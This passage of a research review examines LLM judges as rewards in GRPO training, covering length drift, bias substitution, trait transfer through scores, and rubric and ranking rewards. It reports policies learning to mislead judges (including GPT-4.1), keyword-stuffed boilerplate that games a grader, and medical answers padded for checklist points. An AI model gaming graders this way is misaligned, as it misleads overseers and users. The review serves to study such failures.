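A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses did little to predict how training with it would turn out. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the reference judge rated the policies trained with the 14B judge much lower. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent the reward hacking.

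The high scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned a consistent way to mislead the reference judge. Several changes to the reference judge's prompt, including rules against this behavior, didn't stop it. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on that benchmark.

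Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning makes a smaller judge more effective. Another possible explanation is that the smaller judge, by imitating the reference judge, learned its weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to mislead the smaller judge could also mislead the reference judge. This would explain why reasoning judges trained without imitation didn't produce policies that scored highly with the reference judge. Imitation can't explain why the outputs also misled GPT-4.1, but OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share some weaknesses. A second judge from the same developer may therefore be a limited safeguard.

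### Length as a sign of drift

Length is the easiest kind of drift to track. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites earlier work that found longer responses accounted for most of the reward gains in reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, the reward usually comes from a model trained on people's preferences. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B this way with standard GRPO doubled its average response length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length was mostly unnecessary.

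Prompted judges can have the same effect. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge became long-winded and kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said. These habits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers found too expensive to use in training. Soumik found that Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored concise answers, which suggests that some judges might push a policy toward brevity instead.

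GRPO can lengthen a policy's answers even when the reward depends only on correctness, so longer answers don't prove that a judge is biased. *Cliff* (2026) derives the conditions under which this happens. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt, so the total push toward length in a group is the sum of each attempt's advantage multiplied by its length. Suppose four right answers average 600 tokens and four wrong ones average 500. With an answer reward, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the sum is 4 × 600 − 4 × 500 = 400, and the policy learns to write longer answers. If the wrong answers were longer, the sum would be negative.

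When a judge's score is the reward, training pushes the policy toward longer or shorter attempts depending on how the score varies with length within the group. If eight attempts are equally good and the judge adds a bonus for every 100 tokens, the longest get the largest advantages, however small the bonus.

The algorithm can have its own length bias. *Beyond Passing Tests* also cites research showing that GRPO artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. This seems to contradict the derivation in *Cliff*, but the two probably concern different versions of GRPO. The original version divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than in a short one. To find out whether a judge changed response length, researchers should therefore compare the judge with an answer reward under the same version of GRPO.

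### Runs without visible drift

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, made this comparison for Qwen3-1.7B on math problems. They tested two judges built on the same 27B model, each of which estimated the probability that the final answer was correct without seeing the correct answer. One judge was an ordinary language model, whose probabilities came from the options it could write. The other had an additional component trained to make decisions. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted both on 1,024 labeled answers so that a reward of 0.8 would mean roughly an 80% chance of being right. After 100 steps, the policies performed as follows on a math benchmark:

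| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 856 |
| Decision judge | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Correct answers | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The policy trained with the decision judge wrote much longer answers, but so did the one trained on correct answers, which suggests that the extra length was useful. The policy trained with the ordinary judge became more accurate without writing longer answers. Throughout training, the decision judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This suggests that the policy was not learning to exploit the judge, which should have raised the average reward relative to accuracy.

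These results show that training on a judge's score doesn't always produce drift, at least early on. But the runs lasted only 100 steps, while the sharp change in Liu and colleagues' policies came after 700 or more. Agnihotri and Kapoor did only one run per reward, and their company built the decision judge. Their judges also answered a narrow factual question instead of rating the overall quality of the reasoning, and their version of GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation.

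The decision judge did less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy usually got wrong. Its average estimate was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy wasn't getting better at fooling it. However, the adjustment made to the judge's estimates on other problems didn't work for these.

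### Correcting one bias can cause another

Penalizing length is an obvious remedy, but the policy may change in other ways to raise its reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 GRPO steps using a model trained on preferences as the reward, with four runs for each of three length penalties:

reward = preference score − λ × tokens / 100

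With λ = 4, the penalty subtracted four points for every 100 tokens. It shortened responses as intended, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as bias substitution, in which a policy that can no longer earn reward through length earns it through confidence instead. The penalty could also discourage qualifications such as "I think" and "it may depend" directly, because they use tokens. Either way, a researcher who checked only length would conclude that the correction had worked.

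They also prove that testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses can't show whether it has removed the bias, replaced it with another, or made the policy worse. Such a set doesn't show what a policy will write after training on the new reward. They recommend optimizing at least two policies against the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness together. None of the 30 published bias corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to establish that it had worked.

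The form of the penalty matters too. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a training run that used a judge and tested three ways to control the length of the policy's reasoning. Rewarding the shortest reasoning led the policy to stop reasoning altogether. Penalizing lengths outside a target range shortened reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on a math exam by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty, which didn't pull the policy toward a particular length. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, adding a reward based on length also led to new kinds of reward hacking.

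### Traits that pass through scores alone

A judge's scores can also transfer a preference that has no visible connection to the task. Kim and Choi (2026) showed this in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* with two small policies, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model that had been instructed or fine-tuned to love a certain animal, such as elephants. The policy never saw any text from the judge. Its reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to each list, and the rules barred the animals' names from the lists.

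To isolate the effect of the preference, Kim and Choi repeated each run from the same starting point with a judge that preferred another animal, such as tigers. They measured how much more probable the policy found the first animal's name than the second's on 40 test items, using the difference in log-probability, B. The transfer after 80 GRPO steps was

S = ½ × (change in B with the elephant judge − change in B with the tiger judge)

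Kim and Choi combined two policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 experiments. They excluded two because the untrained policy too often failed to write valid lists. The other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs each. In 17 of these, they found transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, always toward the judge's preferred animal.

The transfer seems to depend on small accidental associations. A judge that prefers an animal gives slightly higher scores to invented words that share letters with its name, or to numbers of a certain size. When GRPO makes those lists more likely, it also changes the weights that affect the policy's preference. For a single small step, the change is approximately

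change in B ≈ learning rate × Σ A_i · k_i

where A_i is the advantage of list i and k_i is how much more likely that list would become if the policy moved toward preferring elephants. The preference transfers if the judge tends to give high scores to lists with a positive k.

In two of the settings, Kim and Choi gave both policies the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. The transfer disappeared, although the policies still changed about as much overall. Replacing the scores with their ranks within the group had no detectable effect on transfer, so a ranking can carry a judge's hidden preference without the exact scores.

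The effects were small. Where Kim and Choi found transfer, S was mostly between 0.01 and 0.08. An S of 0.035 means the relative likelihood of the two names differed by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07, between the two policies. The animal the policy named in its own answers shifted in only two settings, and the evidence for that shift did not hold up after correction for the number of tests.

Kim and Choi also tested judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, with 40 pairs of runs in each of 12 settings. After 80 steps, six settings showed transfer, four toward the answers the judge favored and two away from them. The largest standardized effect was 0.95, for a judge that favored harsh answers, which means the shift was fairly consistent across runs. But even the biggest changes in the policy's implied choices were about one percentage point.

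Transfer also required the judge and policy to be closely related. No setting with a judge from the other model family met the standard for transfer, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges. Jia and colleagues used an OpenAI judge to train a Qwen policy, so trait transfer probably mattered little in their run. Kim and Choi also used log-probabilities as the reward, and did not test whether a prompted judge's scores for reasoning transfer traits in the same way.

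Their experiments also provide some evidence about self-preference in training. The part of the score that the two judges shared had a correlation of 0.98 to 1.00 with the policy's own estimate of how likely each list was. Training therefore pushed the policy toward its most typical outputs. This follows largely from using log-probability as the reward. A prompted judge might not have the same effect, particularly since Yang and colleagues found that some judges favor their own answers and others mark them down.

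### When visible reasoning earns the reward

People may read a model's reasoning to learn how it reached an answer, or to notice when it misbehaves. If the reasoning earns a reward for looking careful, the policy may learn to write careful-looking reasoning without using it to reach the answer. A judge that sees only the text can't reliably tell whether the policy used the reasoning. Strict accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because a justification written to fit an answer the policy has already chosen is consistent with that answer.

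*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a related failure in a system that automatically improved a model's prompt. One of its judges scored the model's explanations of its decisions and gave a lot of weight to certain terms. The system changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms. Scores rose, but the passage added nothing to the explanations. The system did not change the model's weights, but training a policy on the same judge's scores would reward the same behavior.

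One solution is to hide the reasoning from the judge. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a judge that also did not see the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning removes the direct reward for making it persuasive, but Yu and colleagues found that training on answers can still change it.

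But a judge without access to the reasoning can't do what Jia and colleagues wanted, because a policy that misreads the magnets and picks the right option by luck would again earn full reward. Researchers could instead have the policy write a separate explanation for the judge and leave the original reasoning unscored. The judge could then penalize a faulty argument, but it still couldn't determine whether that argument had produced the answer.

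Yu and colleagues' test of whether a model uses its reasoning could help measure the harm from scoring that reasoning directly. If a judge's scores for the reasoning rose during training while the answers depended less on it, that would be evidence that the policy was learning to write reasoning to get high scores from the judge.

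## Do separate rubric checks give a better reward?

A judge's own preferences affect its judgment less when it only has to decide whether a trajectory contains a certain step than when it rates the reasoning overall. Jia and colleagues built on this idea in October 2025, arguing against holistic scores. Their method, AutoRubric, gives the judge a short list of steps for each problem and rewards the policy for the share of them that its trajectory contains.

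### How AutoRubric builds and uses a rubric

The steps come from the policy's own correct solutions. Jia and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the answer reward alone for one pass through the training problems. The resulting model then attempted each problem eight times. If at least four attempts reached the right final answer, the researchers gave those attempts to gpt-oss-120b, a larger text-only model, along with the question and the correct answer. They asked it to find the steps the attempts had in common and write them up as criteria.

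A step that appears in most of the correct attempts is probably necessary, while one that appears only once may be a detour or a mistake. The prompt also requires the model to check every calculation, leave out wrong ones even if several attempts contain them, and return an empty rubric if the attempts contradict each other too much.

For the tunnel problem, in which a truck 3.2 metres wide must fit under a semicircle of radius 3.4 metres, a rubric might have three criteria:

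1. Half the truck's width is 1.6 metres.
2. The height h satisfies h² + 1.6² = 3.4².
3. Solving this gives a greatest height of 3 metres.

During training, gpt-oss-20b reads each new trajectory and marks every criterion as satisfied or not. The rubric reward is the fraction satisfied,

r = criteria satisfied / criteria in the rubric

and the total reward is

R = λ · v + (1 − λ) · r

where v is the answer reward and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its share. The trajectory that calculated 0.4 metres and then chose 3 without explanation would still earn the answer reward, but it would fail at least the third criterion.

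This procedure produced rubrics for 26,144 of the 38,870 training problems (67.3%), with an average of 3.47 criteria each. The requirement of four correct attempts excludes most of the hard problems. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, it will almost certainly get at least four of its eight attempts right, but the chance falls to 64% if it solves the problem half the time and 11% if it solves it a quarter of the time. AutoRubric therefore mostly guides the reasoning on problems that the policy can already solve fairly often. Whole groups of answers also tend to be right on these problems, and the answer reward alone then provides no learning signal.

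### What the ablation found

Jia and colleagues compared AutoRubric with an answer reward alone and with a judge that had no problem-specific rubric. The figures are percentages averaged over five benchmarks:

| Reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.75 | 47.06 | 6.69 |
| Answer and judge without a rubric | 53.11 | 49.43 | 3.68 |
| Answer and judge with a rubric | 55.26 | 53.24 | 2.02 |

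Compared with the answer reward, the judge without a rubric raised strict accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered standard accuracy by 0.6. So roughly the kind of judge the paper had argued against still made the policy's answers more consistent with its reasoning. Adding the rubric raised strict accuracy by another 3.8 points and standard accuracy by 2.2.

The comparison is only approximate because Jia and colleagues don't give the prompt for the judge without a rubric. Elsewhere they say it used general judging criteria, so it may not have given exactly the kind of holistic score they criticized.

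They also report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so the fall of 0.6 could easily be chance. AutoRubric beat the answer reward in three further comparisons of standard accuracy: by 2.0 points after longer training, by 0.6 with a tenth of the data, and by 1.3 on a separate set of geometry problems. In another experiment, both accuracy measures rose as they gave rubrics to a larger share of the training problems. These results make it fairly likely that AutoRubric is better than checking answers alone. But none of these runs included a judge without a rubric, so the evidence that a rubric improves the judge comes from one run with a rubric and one without.

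Strict accuracy also suits AutoRubric particularly well because its criteria describe a route to the correct answer. A trajectory that satisfies all of them and gives the right answer will nearly always be consistent. The judge without a rubric had to detect inconsistencies unaided.

### More levels, less noise or more information?

AutoRubric's reward is also coarse, though Jia and colleagues had criticized holistic scores for being too coarse. With equal weights, three criteria allow four different rewards and four allow five, no more than the number of points described in their 2026 holistic prompt.

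In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) argue that separate criteria allow many more reward levels than a single overall score. If four yes/no criteria have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, each of the 16 possible combinations earns a different reward. With equal weights, only five different rewards are possible. Using the judge's probability of a yes instead of its verdict would also add levels, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) warns that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they differ little from yes/no verdicts.

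A rubric could still produce fewer ties than a holistic judge if its scores were spread more evenly across its few levels. Suppose each of four criteria is met 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two trajectories then get the same rubric reward 36% of the time, compared with 68% for the saturated judge in the earlier example. Jia and colleagues report no tie rates, so fewer ties could explain part of their gain. The benefit would be smaller for very short rubrics. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) left out questions with very few criteria because they gave trivial rewards and little to learn from.

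Bhattarai and colleagues' second argument is about noise. If the judge's errors on m equally weighted criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the average has a variance of only τ²/m. But a judge that misunderstands a trajectory will probably get several criteria wrong together. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance is

τ² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

Using four criteria reduces the variance by 75% if their errors are independent, but by only 37.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the extra criteria don't reduce it at all. The halo effect would raise the correlation, especially when the judge checks every criterion in one reply, as AutoRubric's does.

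The criteria can also be correlated because later steps in the mathematics depend on earlier ones. A policy that miscalculates half the truck's width will fail all three tunnel criteria, and one that sets up the equation correctly will usually solve it. Most trajectories would then score near 0 or 1, much as they do under an answer reward.

Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with rubrics and raised its score on held-out rubrics from 26.1% to 71.7%. Their experiment doesn't test either argument, because they didn't train a policy with a holistic judge for comparison, and the same judge model supplied the rewards and the test scores.

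A simpler explanation for AutoRubric's gain is that the rubric gives the judge extra information. It includes the correct intermediate results, and it can also describe the picture to a text-only judge. In the magnet question, for instance, a criterion could state that two south poles face each other. The judge could then fail a trajectory that describes one of them as a north pole, an error a text-only holistic judge has no way to detect. The ablation therefore changed both the format of the judgment and the information available to the judge.

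### Separating the information from the format

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that helps separate the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians. The four runs below gave the judge different material, but it always returned one overall score from 1 to 10. The figures are percentages on 1,000 held-out conversations.

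| | Judge without a rubric | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9 | 32.0 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 | 35.9 |

Without a rubric, the judge compared each response directly with the reference answer. With a rubric, the reference answer went to the model that wrote the criteria.

A rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. A reference answer added about as much, 7.8 points without a rubric and 3.9 with one. A good reference answer therefore seems able to provide much of the benefit of a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed the judge with a reference answer, but the difference in this comparison was 0.3 points.

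The extra information doesn't have to come from a stronger model. In a similar experiment, rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote without a reference answer led to a score of 32.7%, even though the same model was the judge. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%. Both are far above the 23.9% reached without a rubric. Rubrics plausibly help because they set the standard in advance. Without one, the judge has no fixed standard for what a good answer should contain, and may apply different ones to two responses to the same question. This would support Jia and colleagues' complaint that equal holistic scores may not mean equal quality, even within a group.

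But HealthBench itself uses checklists, so policies trained with checklists had an advantage on the test. What appears to be the same setup also scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another, for no obvious reason. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, training with checklists beat training with the plain overall score by a smaller margin, up to 7% in relative terms.

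None of the four runs in the table used separate checks, so a rubric can greatly improve a judge that gives a single overall score.

### The same rubric, added up or judged whole

Gunjal and colleagues call the usual method of combining separate checks *explicit aggregation*. The judge gives a verdict c_j of 0 or 1 on each criterion, and a program calculates

R = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the criterion's weight. AutoRubric's fraction is the case in which all the weights are equal. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, so this is a holistic score with a rubric as guidance.

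Implicit aggregation did better overall in their experiments. One of their training questions, about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should get in the first four hours, shows why adding up checks can go wrong. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. The rubric has seven criteria, and their weights total 5.3 (1.0 for each essential criterion, 0.7 for each important one, 0.3 for each optional one and 0.9 for each pitfall to avoid).

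Suppose one response covers everything except the recommended dose. It earns 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. A shorter response applies the formula, gives the dose, explains why doctors correct the imbalance only partly at first, and warns about correcting it too fast. It leaves out the detailed working and two points about the patient's readings, so it earns 3.6 out of 5.3, or 0.68. The first response gets the higher reward even though it doesn't answer the question. A judge giving an overall score could decide that the missing dose outweighs everything else.

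*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the same criteria and changed only how the criteria became a reward. They measured coverage, which is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, and appropriateness, which is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria. The second set asks whether the response makes the right decision for this user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. The results are averages of three runs:

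| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate checks, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| One overall score, with the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |

When both used the same criteria, the overall score beat the separate checks by 10.7 points on appropriateness and also did better on coverage. The gap in appropriateness is much larger than the variation between runs. The overall score also did better than the separate checks with an 8-billion-parameter policy and in training on general dialogue.

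All three rewards made the policy less appropriate than before training, so the overall score only did less harm. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both measures. It agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure), but the results still depend on one model's grading of what is appropriate.

The advantage was much smaller in science, where adding up separate checks lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points and switching to an overall score recovered at most 3.2 of them. Many of the science criteria require a derivation, such as working out a threshold energy. Mathematical reasoning is probably closer to these derivations than to medical advice, so the medical result doesn't mean that AutoRubric would have done better with an overall score, which nobody has tested.

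One clear advantage of separate checks is that different judges agree more. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to rank 16 language models on 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave an overall score with a checklist as guidance, the two that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. When the judges gave a yes/no verdict on each criterion instead, they agreed on the rank of 14 models, and on all 16 after the researchers removed poor criteria.

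*Prosa* filtered its criteria using verdicts from the same judges and models, so some of the final agreement may come from fitting the criteria to those verdicts. Its rankings also average over about a thousand conversations, while GRPO needs to order a few attempts at one problem. Much of the disagreement between judges may not affect training, which normally uses one judge throughout. Consistency between judges is useful when researchers compare finished models, but *Prosa* doesn't show that such consistency produces a better reward.

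### Collecting the easy points

A weighted sum lets a policy make up for missing a hard criterion by meeting much easier ones. For example, a reminder to stay hydrated can add as much reward as a correct decision about emergency care, which takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not have. The policy can then raise its reward fastest by adding reminders.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found signs of this incentive before any training. The researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning an item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and rephrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved it by about as much.

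After training, the policy's answers became about four times as long, as the reward encouraged. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. A version whose answers were 42% shorter scored 27.1 on appropriateness, barely above the original 26.0. Giving critical criteria three times the weight didn't help either.

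Grouping criteria did help. A response receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group, so meeting one more criterion raises the expected reward mainly when the policy is already likely to meet the rest. If a group has three criteria and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time each, independently, then meeting the third adds 81% of the group's weight on average. If the policy meets those two only 20% of the time each, meeting the third adds 4%. The policy can still compensate for a failed group by completing another one.

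The researchers also had a model rewrite each group as a short description that names a condition for failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8 in medicine, about the same as the overall score. In science it recovered 7.5 points, more than twice as much as any method that kept the original wording.

AutoRubric is less exposed to this problem because it also rewards the correct answer, and a policy can't pass a check for a calculation just by mentioning its topic. But its judge requires calculations to appear explicitly, which may be one reason its policy wrote longer responses than the policy rewarded only for correct answers. Some of that extra length is presumably the reasoning that Jia and colleagues wanted.

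### Solutions that take another route

A trajectory can be correct and still fail a rubric because it uses an unusual method. In the tunnel problem, a policy could find the angle whose cosine is 1.6/3.4 and multiply its sine by 3.4. This also gives 3 metres, but the solution would not include the equation in the second criterion.

AutoRubric prompts the judge to accept mathematically equivalent formulas. In one example, the rubric uses a and b for two lengths while the trajectory uses x, and the judge still matches them correctly. But recognizing the same step in different notation is easier than recognizing that another method makes the step unnecessary. Jia and colleagues don't measure how often their judge rejects valid alternative methods.

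AutoRubric takes its criteria from steps that correct attempts share, which offers some protection against penalizing a valid alternative method. If half of the correct attempts use Pythagoras and half use trigonometry, they will share only the steps that both methods need. But if seven use Pythagoras and one uses trigonometry, the rubric may require Pythagoras.

Giving the answer reward more weight wouldn't always help. Suppose all eight attempts have the right answer, but seven meet every criterion and the eighth, an unusual solution, meets only half. Raising λ, the weight on the answer reward, narrows the gap between their rewards. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels out the size of the gap, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 for any λ below 1. Writing a separate rubric for each known method and using the highest score might help.

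### Missing and mistaken criteria

AutoRubric's criteria list what a trajectory should contain, so an extra mistake doesn't lower the score unless it keeps the trajectory from meeting one of them. For example, the flawed solution to the door problem correctly divides 8.0 by 0.4 to get 20 before it goes wrong. Both this trajectory and the sound one could meet a criterion that required the calculation 8.0 / 0.4 = 20.

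Researchers can add criteria for mistakes to avoid, as Xie and colleagues did in their step-by-step rubrics, but whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate those mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without such criteria. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics was poor at predicting what the policy would get wrong. Xie and colleagues' rubric writer had an advantage because it could compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

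Criteria can also be wrong. All of AutoRubric's source attempts come from one model, which may misread the same detail of a picture several times and still reach the right answer. The model that writes the rubric isn't given the picture and may turn the misreading into a criterion. If some attempts in a later group meet this criterion, it rewards them for the mistake, and it will do so again in every epoch. It has no effect when no attempt in the group meets it, because it then lowers every reward equally.

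Jia and colleagues asked two graduate students to rate 100 rubrics from 1 to 5 for relevance and correctness. The average was 4.18, which suggests that most of the rubrics were good. However, the students agreed less strongly than the paper claims, since their ratings differed by an average of 0.82 points.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes more safeguards. Several models write a rubric independently, and another step keeps only the criteria that most of the models support and removes duplicates. The prompt also requires a check that the reference answer meets every essential criterion. This check should catch many criteria that would reject a good answer, but it can't detect missing criteria.

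Malaquias Junior and colleagues instead tested criteria on real responses. They removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, that the worst model passed but the two best failed, or that got different verdicts in identical runs. This eliminated 34.9% of the 12,920 criteria. Many of these may have been correct but uninformative, and a criterion that all attempts pass is mostly harmless in GRPO.

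### The cost of rubrics

AutoRubric increased the time per training step by about 40% compared with the answer reward alone. Most of the added time comes from using a judge at all. AutoRubric checks all the criteria for a trajectory in one call, so a group of eight takes eight calls, the same as with a holistic score. Checking each criterion separately would take about 28 calls. Zhang and colleagues found that separate calls usually produced better policies than batched ones, so batching may make AutoRubric faster but its policies somewhat worse.

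Building the rubrics takes extra compute. Eight attempts at 38,870 problems come to about 311,000 trajectories, as many as the policy produces in one epoch of training, and the model that generates them needs an epoch of training first. Researchers can then reuse the rubrics in later runs. The method also needs verified answers to select the correct attempts. For open-ended tasks, the criteria have to come from another source, such as an expert, a reference answer or another model.

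## Does ranking trajectories side by side give a better reward?

A rubric lists what a judge should look for in a trajectory. We can also help the judge by showing it several attempts at the same problem and asking which are better. GRPO rewards each attempt relative to the others in its group, so the judge needs to compare the attempts correctly but doesn't need to work out whether one deserves 0.6 or 0.8 in absolute terms.

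### Scoring a group in one call

OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward function in a library for training agents, was an early practical version of this idea. A judge reads all the trajectories for one task in a single call, writes a short explanation for each, and scores each from 0 to 1 by how well it achieved the goal. GRPO uses these scores directly as rewards. Agents' trajectories often begin with the same instructions, so RULER includes the shared text only once to save tokens.

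OpenPipe argues that comparing solutions is easier for models than scoring them in isolation, and that GRPO needs only the relative ranking. But the gaps between scores also affect GRPO's advantages. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, while scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1 give +0.77, +0.64 and −1.41, even though the order is the same. RULER's judge therefore still has to estimate how much better one attempt is than another, although it can see them all together.

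OpenPipe, which developed RULER, reports that models trained with it slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. Its results don't include a comparison with a judge that scores each trajectory separately.

### Ranking only the correct answers

Jia and colleagues made that comparison in April 2026, with a reward based only on order. Their judge receives the question, the correct answer, and every attempt in the group that passed the answer check. It sorts these attempts into tiers and can put several in the same tier. The researchers prompt the judge to check the reasoning steps, mark down gaps and miscalculations, and not force an order where it sees no clear difference in quality.

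A program then turns the tiers into win rates. If K attempts are correct, the win rate of attempt i is

w_i = (b_i + ½ · c_i) / (K − 1)

where b_i is the number of correct attempts in lower tiers and c_i is the number of others in the same tier. Subtracting the mean win rate gives the ranking reward, and the total reward is the answer reward plus the ranking reward. In their example, the judge puts A first, ties B and C, and puts D last:

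| Attempt | Win rate | Ranking reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3 + 0) / 3 = 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | (1 + ½) / 3 = 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | (1 + ½) / 3 = 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | (0 + 0) / 3 = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Each pair of attempts shares one point, so the mean win rate is always 0.5 and the ranking reward lies between −0.5 and +0.5. Wrong answers get a total of 0, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. If fewer than two attempts are correct, there is nothing to compare and the ranking reward is zero.

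The ranking rewards in a group add up to zero, so the group's mean total equals the share of correct attempts. If four of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.5. D's total is also 0.5, so its advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce it, even though its answer was right. If more than half the attempts are correct, an attempt that ranks last without a tie gets a negative advantage, even if its answer is right.

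### The controlled comparison

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with four rewards, using the same image problems, two passes through the data and eight attempts per problem. One reward checked only the answer. The others added a process reward model's average step score, a pointwise holistic score, or the ranking reward, each with a weight of 1. The last two used the same judge, gpt-oss-20b. These are the averages on 500 problems from each of five benchmarks, in percent:

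| Reward | Strict accuracy | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.3 | 49.0 | 1.7 |
| Answer only | 47.4 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Answer and process reward model | 46.8 | 49.1 | 2.3 |
| Answer and pointwise score | 52.3 | 53.8 | 1.5 |
| Answer and groupwise ranking | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |

The pointwise score did much better than one would expect from the October 2025 objection. It raised strict accuracy by 4.9 points over the answer reward and nearly eliminated the inconsistency. Groupwise ranking added another 2.4 points, but 2.1 of those came from more correct answers and only 0.3 from better consistency. The process reward model also kept inconsistency low, but almost all of the gain in accuracy disappeared. As in 2025, Jia and colleagues attribute this to the shift away from the examples such a model is trained on.

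Ranking's advantage over pointwise scoring varied across the five benchmarks. Strict accuracy on WeMath rose from 63.8% to 70.8%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain. The other four benchmarks gained an average of 1.3 points, with a slight loss on one. If the two policies had answered separate samples of 2,500 problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.4 points. They answered the same problems, so the standard error is probably smaller, but Jia and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would show how much accuracy varies from run to run.

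Jia and colleagues also tried three other formulas for turning ranks into rewards. With four attempts and no ties, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A formula based on the reciprocal of the rank gives 1, 0.33, 0.11 and 0, so it favors the best attempt more strongly. Across the four formulas, strict accuracy ranged from 53.2% to 54.7%. They conclude that the formula matters much less than the comparison. All four formulas beat the pointwise score, which supports this conclusion, but the worst led by only 0.9 points.

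### What else changed besides the ranking?

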